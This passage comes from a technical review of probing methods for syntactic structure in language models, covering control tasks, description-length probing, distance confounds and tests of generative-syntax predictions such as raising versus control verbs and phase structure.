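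The last column shows that layers with many phrase units also have many sentence units. If these models built small phrases first and sentences later, as BERT seems to, the phrase units should be in earlier layers. But the two methods measure very different things, so this result does not directly contradict the findings on BERT.

Frequency tagging has two advantages over a trained probe. It needs no annotated trees, so the results do not depend on the conventions of Universal Dependencies. It also examines units that contribute to what a layer adds, while a structural probe reads the running total of all the layers so far. But frequency tagging does not show which word depends on which, because a unit that peaks at the phrase rate shows only that something in the text repeats every two words.

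The peaks may come from repeating parts of speech rather than phrases. Most of the English test sentences consist of an adjective, a noun, a verb and another noun. A unit that simply responded to nouns would be active on every second word and peak at 2 Hz, while one that responded to verbs would be active on every fourth word and peak at 1 Hz. An and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such regularities can produce these peaks, which is why they introduced the scrambled control. But scrambling the words destroys the regular order of nouns and verbs along with the phrases, so a unit that only detects nouns would pass the test too.

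In *Sparse Computational Components Contribute Disproportionately to Hierarchical Processing in Language Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) added a further check by testing whether the activations of candidate units followed syntactic depth after controlling for length. They used versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 trained on Chinese. Fewer than 0.4% of all units met their criteria, and these were more common in the deeper layers, as in the earlier result for Llama. Disabling them pushed accuracy on a Chinese reading-comprehension test towards chance, while disabling random units from the same layers had no significant effect. The model evidently relies on the selected units, but it is less clear what they contribute, because reading comprehension requires much more than syntax.

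Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found hardly any peak for syntax across the layers of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They compared whole sentences instead of pairs of words. Each of about 2,000 sentences had a twin with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" was "A clever fox hid behind a bush". At each layer, they joined the hidden states of a sentence's last six tokens into one long vector, and checked whether sentences that were close neighbours in this space also had twins that were close neighbours. Their measure is 0 if the two sets of neighbours are unrelated and 1 if every nearest neighbour matches.

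The similarity between twins was above 0.7 at every layer. The similarity between paraphrases, which share a meaning but differ in structure, was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and it fell clearly only at the last layer. Two much smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, gave broadly similar results. By this measure, the middle layers stand out for meaning but not for syntax.

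Acevedo and colleagues also averaged the vectors of sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence and removed each sentence's component in the direction of that average. This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the right sequence out of 96 from 85% to 10%. When they instead removed an average that captured the sentence's meaning, accuracy stayed at 85%. The part-of-speech pattern is therefore largely linear and separable from meaning.

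Sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence can have different syntactic trees, though. Acevedo and colleagues give an example of two such sentences, one about eating a mango with a spoon and the other about liking the twist in a plot. In the first, "with a spoon" belongs to the verb phrase, while in the second, "in the plot" belongs to "twist". They checked samples of their own sequences and found that each usually corresponded to a single structure.

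The way Acevedo and colleagues built the sentence vectors is a bigger obstacle to reading the flat curve as evidence of hierarchy. They joined the hidden states end to end, which preserves word order. Since the part of speech of many words is clear even in isolation, twins could look similar before any layer had combined one word with another. When they averaged the hidden states instead, which discards most of that order, the similarity was lower but still above 0.4 throughout. The flat curve shows that the pattern of word classes persists from the first layer to the last, but not that the links between words are available from the start.

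### Links to words the model has not read yet

In a left-to-right model, later words cannot change the hidden state at "mouse", so no layer can store the link to "moves" there. The model can complete the link only when it processes "moves" and attention carries information about "mouse" to that position.

A structural probe hides this limit because it measures the distance between two hidden states after the model has read the whole sentence. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) found in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* that GPT-2 XL had a distance correlation of 0.85, the same as BERT-base. They then asked how fixed hidden states could fit a tree that changes as the sentence goes on.

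Their example begins "Even though the band left the party", where "the party" looks like the thing the band left. If the next words are "went on", "the party" is the subject of "went" instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe puts "left" and "party" 1.5 apart and the spanning tree links them. This distance can never change, because both hidden states are fixed. But if the next word, "went", is 1.0 from "party" and 1.2 from "left", Kruskal's algorithm links "went" to both words and rejects the link between "left" and "party", which would close a loop. Eisape and colleagues observed this pattern in GPT-2. The model placed "went" closer to "party" than "left" was, and the old link dropped out of the tree.

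Some properties cannot be corrected this way. In the sentence that ends with "went on", "party" depends directly on the main verb and has a depth of 1. If the sentence had continued with "the fans stayed" instead, "party" would depend on "left" and have a depth of 2. The hidden state at "party" is identical in both cases, so a depth probe must return the same number for both and is wrong for at least one.

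Another problem is that a spanning tree connects every word to some other word, so it cannot show that the head of "party" has not appeared yet. Eisape and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the steps of a parser that keeps unfinished pieces of the tree in a stack. At each step, the probe predicts whether the parser joins the top two pieces, and in which direction, or moves on to the next word. The version that built the most accurate trees applied a small nonlinear network to the hidden states of the words at the roots of the two pieces. It did better than a version based on the structural probe's distances, as expected of a more flexible probe, but that flexibility also makes it weaker evidence that the structure is encoded linearly.

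The order in which links become readable also seems to depend on the type of model. The bottom-up order has so far been found only in BERT. When Someya and colleagues applied derivational probing to GPT-2 small and medium, macro and micro links had nearly the same expected layer. They caution that their method tracks how structure builds up from layer to layer and cannot capture how it builds up from word to word, which matters more in models like GPT-2.

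### What a best layer can and cannot locate

Probe scores often peak too slightly to single out one layer. In Hewitt and Manning's results for BERT-large, layer 15 scored 0.8 points higher than layer 16 on UUAS, but layer 16 did better on distance correlation and at finding the root. The best layer therefore depends on the metric, and it can also change with the grammatical contrast that researchers test.

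Ordinary probes usually do worse on the last layers, but in derivational probing, BERT's scores level off around the middle layers and do not fall afterwards. Someya and colleagues attribute the difference to their weighted averages, which let a probe on a late layer draw on all the earlier ones. The decline with ordinary probes shows that the tree is harder to read from the last layers alone, but it is not evidence that the model has stopped using the tree, since later layers may already have acted on it.

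Even if the peak is sharp, the model may have computed the structure at an earlier layer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever layer 5 writes there is still present at layers 6 and 7 unless one of them cancels it. If layer 5 identified "mouse" as the subject of "moves" and layer 7 made this information easier to separate from the rest of the hidden state, the probe would score highest at layer 7 rather than layer 5. An early layer might also hold the link in a nonlinear form that a linear probe misses, and the score would then rise at the layer that converts it to a linear form. Kunz and Kuhlmann's results are consistent with the structure being computed before the peak, since the largest gain in their BERT models came several layers before the best score.

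The peak also does not show where the model turns the information into an answer. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, studied sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", in which John is to leave, whereas in "John told Mary to leave" it is Mary. They trained linear probes to pick the right noun from the hidden states, and in Qwen3 models their accuracy stayed high through the final layers. They also applied the model's output matrix, which normally converts the last hidden state into scores for the next token, to the hidden states of every layer. In instruction-tuned models, activation patching indicated that the relevant layer for this readout was about ten layers later than the one for the probe.

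Lu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, and their test set has only 48 items across three languages. The output matrix may also miss an answer that is already present in an earlier layer, because training fits it to the final one. Still, a gap of ten layers is a good reason not to assume that the model uses the structure at the layer where a probe does best.

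## What else can produce a high probe score

Comparing layers is informative only if a probe's score reflects the language model. But the probe is also trained, so it could find many links by memorizing words, using their meanings, or joining nearby words. Researchers have tested each of these explanations and found that closeness accounts for much of the pattern in the scores, while memorization is mainly a problem for probes more flexible than the structural probe.

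### Memorized labels

A probe trained to label parts of speech might label "mouse" a noun because the hidden state encodes that it is one, or because the probe identifies the word and has memorized its label from the training data. The accuracy is the same in both cases. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can achieve by memorizing alone. Its control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the 45 tags of the real task in roughly their usual proportions. If "mouse" is assigned "adverb", it keeps that tag in every sentence. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, the probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag.

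They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For the first recurrent layer of ELMo, the numbers were as follows:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units also learned nearly all the random ones, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made memorizing harder and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

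For dependency links, the control task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "cat" gets the last-word rule, its head in "The mouse by the cat moves" is "moves". A probe that scores each pair of words with a single matrix found 89.0% of the true heads and 82.4% of the random ones, a selectivity of only 6.6. A probe with a hidden layer did better on the random heads (93.0%) than on the true ones (92.3%). Simplicity is evidently less of a safeguard for links than for parts of speech, although this control task is also easier because each word has one of three rules instead of one of 45 tags.

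The structural probe is much worse at memorizing, because one matrix has to produce the right distances for every sentence. In Limisiewicz and Mareček's tests, its distances matched real trees far better than random ones, even though it had trained on those random trees.

Researchers still use this reasoning to choose probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, cites Hewitt and Liang to justify its linear probes. It also tests each probe only on questions that the probe was not trained on, because hidden states from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

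Low selectivity is harder to interpret. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, it leaves open whether the probe used the relevant structure or some spurious feature, and does not show that the structure is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its own probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although a different test in the same paper had suggested the opposite.

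Hidden states can help a probe learn random labels, because some of them make it easier to tell which word they belong to. When Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo, the linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They attribute this to word identity being harder to read from the second layer. If so, selectivity depends on both the probe and the layer, and a difference in selectivity between layers may have nothing to do with grammar.

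### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that also reflects how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending one of 45 possible tags takes log₂ 45 bits, or about 5.5. With a probe that gives the correct tag a probability *p*, it takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when *p* is 0.99. Bob also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to send it.

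One way to include this cost is the online code. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at the full price. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the predictions to encode the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in steps that roughly double the amount of data. The total length is

L = *t*₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(batch *i* + 1)

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K the number of possible labels, and *p*ᵢ the probe trained on the first *i* batches. If the hidden states show a clear pattern, the probe picks it up from few examples and most of the data is cheap to send. The other method, the variational code, counts the bits needed for the probe's weights directly, and spends fewer of them on weights that need not be precise. The two methods gave similar results. These are the variational figures for a probe with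 two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Code length, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags but needed a much longer code for them. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational method also removes units the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

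They also compared trained and untrained networks on naming the relation between two linked words. The variational code took 158 kilobits with ELMo's word vectors, 103 with an untrained network on top of them, and 80 with the trained first layer. Training made the relations easier to read, but randomly mixing in context accounted for 55 kilobits of the 78-kilobit reduction. The probe's 94.0% accuracy on the trained layer is much weaker evidence of what the model learned than it seems, since a probe on the untrained network reached 90.3%.

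### Information that was in the sentence anyway

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that finds structure and a probe that learns the task. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the annotation, such as a part of speech or a relation, R is the hidden state, and H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty about the annotation that disappears once the hidden state is known. For the hidden states of a whole sentence S, the argument goes as follows:

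1. Processing data cannot add information. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they contain at most as much information about the annotation as the sentence does.
2. Different sentences practically never produce identical vectors, so one could in principle recover the sentence from its hidden states. Recovering it is also a form of processing, so the sentence contains at most as much information as the hidden states.
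3. The two amounts are therefore equal.

On this view, it is pointless to ask whether BERT's hidden states contain a sentence's syntax, because those of a network with random weights would contain it too, provided that the network gives different sentences different vectors. The view also implies that no probe is too powerful, since a probe's errors can only make the estimate of mutual information too low. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe available.

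They object to control tasks for related reasons. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere. So the best solution is a lookup table with no trained parameters, which returns the label seen in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Rewarding selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is an essential part of knowing a language.

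People usually reply that the proof is correct but that probes measure how easily the structure can be extracted. An encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text, but it is of little use to a reader who can't decrypt it. Ease of extraction also matters inside a transformer, because an attention head's query and key matrices are linear maps. The head can use structure that a linear probe recovers, but it could not directly use structure that takes a deep network to extract.

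Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reply and agree that simple probes may show whether later components could readily use the information. They object that nobody had properly defined ease of extraction, which involves more than the number of layers in the probe. Description length is one candidate measure, since it accounts for both the probe and the data it needs. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a field still divided between those who want the simplest probe and those who want the most expressive one.

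Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much BERT adds to fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. They used a multilingual BERT and deep nonlinear probes in 11 languages. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than fastText in only five languages. For naming the relation between a word and its head, BERT's estimate was higher in all 11, but the largest gain was 12%, in English.

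That 12% is a share of the total uncertainty in English relation labels, which is 4.48 bits. FastText leaves 1.00 bit unresolved and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that fastText leaves. The probe was also given each word's head, so the experiment did not test whether hidden states show which words are linked. In Hewitt and Manning's study, word vectors were much worse at identifying these links than a baseline that joined each word to the next.

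### Word meaning

A probe might infer the links between words from their meaning rather than from syntax, just as a person can guess how "mouse", "eats" and "cheese" are related in any order. To separate syntax from meaning, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, took the test sentences of an English Universal Dependencies treebank and replaced words with invented ones of the same detailed part of speech. This keeps the syntactic tree but removes most of the meaning. For example, "The mouse by the cat moves" might become "The blorn by the tave quibs". Diego-Simón and colleagues cite this study as evidence that probe performance can be misleading because it does not generalize to such sentences.

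However, invented words are new to the language model too, not just to the probe. The model may split them into unusual pieces and produce poorer hidden states, which would lower the score even if the probe didn't use meaning. Nonsense made of real words avoids this problem. When Arps and colleagues tested RoBERTa on such text, the score for phrase structure fell by only about ten points.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested whether probes rely on familiar combinations of words by looking at surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in context. Probes that relied on such combinations should do worse when the linked words are unexpected. On ordinary web text, surprisal made little or no difference to accuracy. In generated sentences with one prepositional phrase, accuracy rose slightly with the surprisal of the head and fell slightly with that of the dependent.

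These factors can overlap, since an unexpected word may also be far from its head. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on several properties of each true link to predict whether the polar probe would find it. Linear distance and syntactic depth were the best predictors, while surprisal had a weaker and less consistent effect.

They infer that probes should do better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested links. This conflicts with the earlier result on invented words, but the surprisal test used real words, which have meanings and familiar spellings even when they are unexpected. The surprisal result is good evidence that probes do not depend on predictable wording, but a probe could still use the meanings of individual words.

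### Words that stand close together

Nearness is a more serious problem. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained structural and polar probes on 11,827 sentences of web text, using hidden states from layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They tested the probes on other sentences from the same source and on 80,000 generated sentences, in which they could vary one property at a time:

| Sentence type | Example | What changes |
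|---|---|---|
| Adverbs as filler | The mouse quickly and silently moves | distance, without attractors |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | distance and number of attractors |
| Center embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | depth, distance and number of attractors |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | depth, at a constant distance |

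All sentences except the fillers have one to three levels of nesting, and three levels are already hard for people to follow. The researchers counted the link between a verb and its subject as correct if the predicted tree contained it.

In the sentences with adverbs, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. These sentences had no competing nouns, so the drop must have come from the distance, or at least from the adverbs that created it. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the polar probe depended less on surface cues because it also had to learn relation types.

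In the web text, the probes were also less accurate on links whose head words were further from the root. At a depth of 10, they were about as accurate as a baseline that measures distances between the raw hidden states without the trained matrix.

In center-embedded sentences, the deepest links between subject and verb are also the shortest. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", "fox" and "protects" have the deepest link but are adjacent, while "mouse" and "moves" have the shallowest link and are farthest apart. The probes did better on the inner links than on the outer ones, so distance mattered more than depth. In right-branching sentences, where each subject is next to its verb, accuracy fell with depth, although it was higher on the last link than on those in the middle.

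Attractors add to the problem. With just one, in a prepositional phrase as in "The mouse by the cat moves", wrong trees outnumbered correct ones. The polar probe tended to link the verb to both "mouse" and "cat". A tree has no loops, so it cannot contain both of these links and the true link between "cat" and "mouse". Scoring only the link between "mouse" and "moves" would count such a tree as correct. BERT-large made this mistake somewhat less often than the left-to-right models, perhaps because its hidden states at "mouse" and "cat" can include information about the verb.

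The probe also seems to use agreement as a cue. It made more errors when the attractor had the same number as the subject ("The mouse by the cat moves") than when it did not ("The mouse by the cats moves"). In the second sentence, "cats" is a less plausible subject because it does not agree with "moves". When a language model chooses a verb form, an attractor with the same number as the subject has the opposite effect and makes the model more confident in the correct form.

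Verbs with the wrong grammatical number led to more errors at every level of nesting, which indicates that number plays a part. The four sentences on Hewitt and Manning's blog had suggested otherwise, but this test was much larger.

Nearness still cannot explain the whole score. The trained probes were much more accurate overall than the raw hidden states, and far more accurate than a baseline that uses only word positions. But they were less accurate on long links than the average suggests. Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, which may bias the probe towards short links. The model may encode syntax in a form that a linear map distorts, or it may encode long links badly. If the training text is the cause, a probe trained on more varied sentences should do better on the same hidden states, whereas no probe could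 recover links that the model does not encode.

### Differences between relations

A score that averages over all links gives most weight to the common relations, many of which link nearby words. To find out why some relations are easier to recover than others, Vigneaux and colleagues tried to predict the probe's accuracy on each of 42 relations from the mean and spread of the log linear distance between linked words, and from the variety of words that serve as heads.

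Their measure of variety takes account of similarity between words:

H = −Σₓ *p*(*x*) log₂ Σᵧ Z(*x*, *y*) *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is how often word *x* occurs as the head of the relation, and Z(*x*, *y*) is the similarity between the vectors of words *x* and *y*, from 0 to 1. If a relation has two equally common heads with a similarity of 0, the variety is 1 bit. If the two heads are near-synonyms with a similarity of 0.8, the variety is about 0.15 bits.

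The three properties explained most of the variation in all five models:

| Model | UUAS (%) | Variation explained (%) | Effect of log distance | Effect of head variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.5 | 74 | −0.252 | −0.082 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 78.8 | 61 | −0.226 | −0.067 |
| ModernBERT-base | 76.2 | 70 | −0.216 | −0.056 |
| GPT-2 | 77.6 | 74 | −0.218 | −0.076 |
| GPT-J-6B | 78.3 | 75 | −0.193 | −0.069 |

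In BERT-base, accuracy is about 17 percentage points lower when the typical distance doubles, and about 8 points lower for each additional bit of head variety. For a given average distance, relations with a wider spread of distances had higher accuracy, probably because they include more very short links.

Distance helps to explain why the probe recovers objects better than subjects. In the *Wall Street Journal* text, nine out of ten links between a verb and its direct object span at most four words. The same share of links spans at most seven words for subjects and 17 for adverbial clauses, the hardest relation. A probe could look worse at subjects simply because they tend to be further from the verb.

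But distance does not affect all relations equally. In "I think he needs cookies", "needs" depends on "think" as the verb of a complement clause. These links can be as long as those of adverbial clauses, yet in BERT-base the probe's accuracy on them hardly changed with distance. If the probe were only linking nearby words, it should do badly on long links of every kind.

The effect of head variety is harder to interpret. Vigneaux and colleagues see it as evidence of a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax, since with a fully general representation of a relation, it should not matter whether the heads resemble one another. The variety of dependents had no comparable effect, and the result barely changed when they measured similarity with BERT's own vectors instead of fastText. But the evidence is a correlation across 42 relations that also differ in other ways, and it could reflect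 a limit of the linear probe rather than of the model. A stronger test would vary the range of heads within one relation while keeping distance constant.

They also probed a version of RoBERTa pretrained on sentences with shuffled word order. This model could learn which words occur together, but not their order in sentences. Its UUAS varied little across layers and never exceeded 9.3%, compared with 81.5% for BERT-base. Linear distance no longer had any measurable effect, and fixed multiword expressions, normally among the easiest relations, were among the hardest.

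This rules out one simple explanation of the high scores, that a linear probe can learn the trees from any set of word vectors. But the shuffled model may be too poor a control to show how much of the usual score comes from word order. A random tree would contain about 2/*n* of the true links in an *n*-word sentence, or about 10% for a typical sentence in this test, which has about 20 words. The shuffled model was therefore at chance level, well below what Hewitt and Manning obtained from word vectors without context. The probe apparently could not get even the lexical cues found in ordinary word vectors from the model's hidden states, so shuffling seems to have removed more than word order.

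### Correlated features

Grammatical properties are hard to separate from the words that have them. A linear classifier given only FastText vectors, which contain no information about the sentence, can predict a word's part of speech with 62.8% accuracy and its type of relation with 41.7%. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and proposes to deal with the overlap by using an encoding probe, which works in the reverse direction and predicts a word's hidden state from known features of the word.

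The method uses linear regression to predict the hidden states from the features, and its score is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation that the features fail to predict. Researchers fit the regression with all the features, then refit it without one group and see how much the unexplained variance rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 50% with both lexical and syntactic features and 54% with lexical features alone. The syntactic features then explain 4 percentage points of the variance that the lexical features do not. A grammatical label that followed from word identity would explain almost no additional variance.

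Shen and colleagues used ordinary probes on a speech model and identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these accuracies do not show which of the two has more influence on the hidden states. The two kinds of probe can also disagree. In the top layers of a speech model trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds, although they contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

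For text, Shen and colleagues used BERT-base's hidden states for about 180,000 word pieces from audiobook transcripts, with FastText vectors as the lexical features. Removing either the lexical or the syntactic features increased the unexplained variance, and removing the lexical ones increased it more. RoBERTa and ModernBERT gave similar results. Shen and colleagues conclude that word identity cannot fully account for the decodability of syntax.

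The evidence for hierarchy is weaker than this suggests, because the syntactic features include the word's position and the length of the sentence, as well as the part of speech, the relation label and the depth of the word and the tree. BERT adds information about position to its input vectors, so a word's position could help to reconstruct its hidden state even if BERT encoded no tree. The features also describe words one at a time and do not specify which words are linked. To isolate hierarchy, researchers would have to keep position and length in the regression and remove only the features that depend on the tree.

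The larger contribution of the lexical features is also uncertain, because they have many more dimensions. In a test on a speech model, reducing the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 left about 57% of their contribution, and reducing them to 10 left about 29%. Like ordinary probes, the encoding probe is observational, so it cannot show whether a feature that explains much of the variation in a hidden state affects the model's output.

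## Sentence sets that differ in structure the probe was not taught

Researchers can also train a structural probe on dependency trees and then apply it, without further training, to sets of sentences that differ only in structure that dependency trees leave out. Within each set, two chosen words are always the same number of links apart, so a probe that matched its training target perfectly would return the same distance for every sentence. If the distances differ, the hidden states must differ along the directions that the probe uses.

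The extra structure comes from generative syntax, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded. Its trees have more nodes than the sentence has words, because they include silent elements and copies of words that have moved. Training a probe on such trees is difficult, since silent elements have no hidden states and linguists disagree about many of the details. Training on dependency trees avoids both problems and cannot bias the probe towards one generative analysis.

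Real probes only approximate their target, though, and the length they give a single link varies with the type of relation. A difference in probe distance could therefore come from word meaning, verb forms or word order, and researchers have to rule these out before attributing the difference to hidden structure.

### "Seemed to annoy" and "wanted to annoy"

"They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him" have the same dependency tree, but generative syntax analyzes them differently. In the first, "they" starts as the subject of "annoy" and moves up to become the subject of "seemed", a raising verb. In the second, "they" is the subject of "wanted", a control verb, from the start, and "annoy" has a silent subject that refers back to "they". The difference shows when the subject is "there". "There seemed to be a mouse stuck in the house" is grammatical, but "There wanted to be a mouse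 stuck in the house" is not.

On many analyses, the clause under a control verb also has an extra syntactic layer at the top, which separates "they" from everything in that clause. If models encode this layer, probe distances across it should be longer after "wanted" than after "seemed". Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested this in two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, using 33,120 sentences with six verbs of each type. She trained the probes on the Penn Treebank and used each model's best layer. She kept a distance only if the predicted tree had the right links for that pair of words, which it did in 88% of cases.

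| Word pair | Links apart | Mean distance, control | Mean distance, raising | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| they – annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 | < 0.001 |
| they – to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 0.035 |
| they – him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 | < 0.001 |
| annoy – him (baseline) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.14 |

The three pairs that cross the clause boundary are further apart after control verbs, by up to about a fifth of a link. The baseline pair, which lies entirely inside the lower clause, shows no difference.

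The result for "to" does not fit the theory well, because the extra layer is above "to" as well as above "annoy". In separate analyses of each model, the difference for "they" and "him" was significant in all eight models and the difference for "they" and "annoy" in seven, but the difference for "they" and "to" was significant only in RoBERTa-large and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Kennedy suspects that hidden states encode structure differently for a word with so little meaning, but neither the size nor the age of a model predicts whether it shows the effect.

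The meaning of the verbs could also explain the result. "They" has a role in the annoying after both verbs, but after "wanted" it also has a role in the wanting. A model that placed the participants of a single event close together would bring "they" nearer to "annoy" and "him" after "seemed", but this would probably not move "to". Kennedy accepts that the additional role could be the cause, but argues that syntax and semantics cannot be fully separated. If the additional role is the cause, the study still shows that the models distinguish the two types of verb, but it is weaker evidence for an extra layer in the clause.

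### The size of the embedded clause

Kennedy's *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT’s Word Representations* (2025) uses questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In all three, "what" is the object of the last verb and one link away from it. In generative syntax, "what" starts next to that verb and moves to the front, out of an embedded clause that gets larger from the first question to the third. Kennedy counts about 11, 13 and 15 steps on the path from "what" to the verb. The paper also includes questions with two embedded clauses, such as "What did you expect her to want him to eat?"

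She applied Hewitt and Manning's own probe for layer 16 of BERT-large to 18,252 sentences, but it linked "what" to the right verb in only 4,034 of them. Questions are rare in the newspaper text the probe learned from. She analysed only the correctly linked sentences, which is a drawback. The probe tends to link words when it places them close together, so this filter removes many of the longest probe distances. It also removes different shares of each sentence type. At the shortest word distance, 55% of finite questions ("think he ate") passed, compared with 35% of bare ones ("see him eat").

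In the remaining sentences, distances were clearly longer for finite clauses than for the other two types. The difference between infinitival clauses ("expect him to eat") and bare ones is less certain. Kennedy reports that distances were significantly longer for infinitival clauses. But according to the coefficients of her statistical model, the infinitival distance minus the bare one is about −0.17 + 0.024 × *n*, where *n* is the number of words between "what" and the verb. The difference is negative until *n* reaches about seven, so the order is the opposite of the predicted one for the simplest questions, such as "What did she expect him to eat?", where *n* is five.

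Finite clauses also differ from the others in having a tensed verb, so BERT might encode only this property and not the size of the clause. Kennedy considers this possibility and argues against it using the difference between infinitival and bare clauses. But that difference changes sign, so finiteness remains a plausible explanation.

### Phases and a reversal of sign

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing Minimalist Phase Structure in LLMs*, tested 13 Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on the same three kinds of question. They based their predictions on phases, a concept from Chomsky's Minimalist Program. In this theory, a speaker's grammar builds a sentence from the bottom up, in stages. A phase is a part of the sentence that closes once it is complete, so later steps can reach only its outer edge. A word like "what", which starts deep in the sentence and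 ends up at the front, has to stop at the edge of each phase on the way.

Two kinds of phrase count as phases here: a transitive verb together with its subject and object, and a full clause of the kind that "that" can introduce. The embedded clause adds a different number of phases in each question:

| Condition | Example | Phases added |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | What did she see him eat? | 0 |
| Infinitival | What did she expect him to eat? | 1 |
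| Finite | What did she think he ate? | 2 |

Chen and Chin generated 1,000 such triples and trained one probe per layer, using a Universal Dependencies treebank of English web text. They measured the distance from "what" to the embedded subject ("him" or "he") and the distance from that subject to its verb ("eat" or "ate"). They calculated each effect by subtracting the average distance in bare questions from the average in infinitival or finite ones.

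They object to the common shortcut of reporting only the layer with the largest effect, because it lets researchers pick a different layer for each comparison, and the chosen layers may not represent the rest of the model. They instead count the layers with a significant effect in the predicted direction and report the median effect across the significant layers. This median still somewhat overstates the typical effect because it excludes the layers without a significant effect.

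In every model, "what" and the embedded subject were further apart in finite questions than in bare ones, with median effects from 0.10 to 0.50. The infinitival effect was smaller, and in three models its median was near zero or slightly negative.

More surprisingly, the distance between the embedded subject and its verb was shorter in finite questions and longer in infinitival ones than in the bare questions. The median effects ranged from −0.10 to −0.29 for finite questions and from 0.08 to 0.31 for infinitival ones, on a scale where one link should measure 1. All 13 models showed both effects at a majority of their layers. The finite effect was negative for all 20 embedded verbs in 11 models and for at least 18 in the other two, so a few frequent word combinations cannot explain it.

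Chen and Chin compare this reversal with what simpler accounts predict for the same pair:

| Account | Finite, compared with bare | Infinitival, compared with bare |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency distance, if it is always one link | same | same |
| Linear distance ("to" intervenes in the infinitival) | same | further apart |
| More structure means more distance | same or further apart | further apart |
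| Words in the same phase are closer | closer | further apart |
| Observed | closer | further apart |

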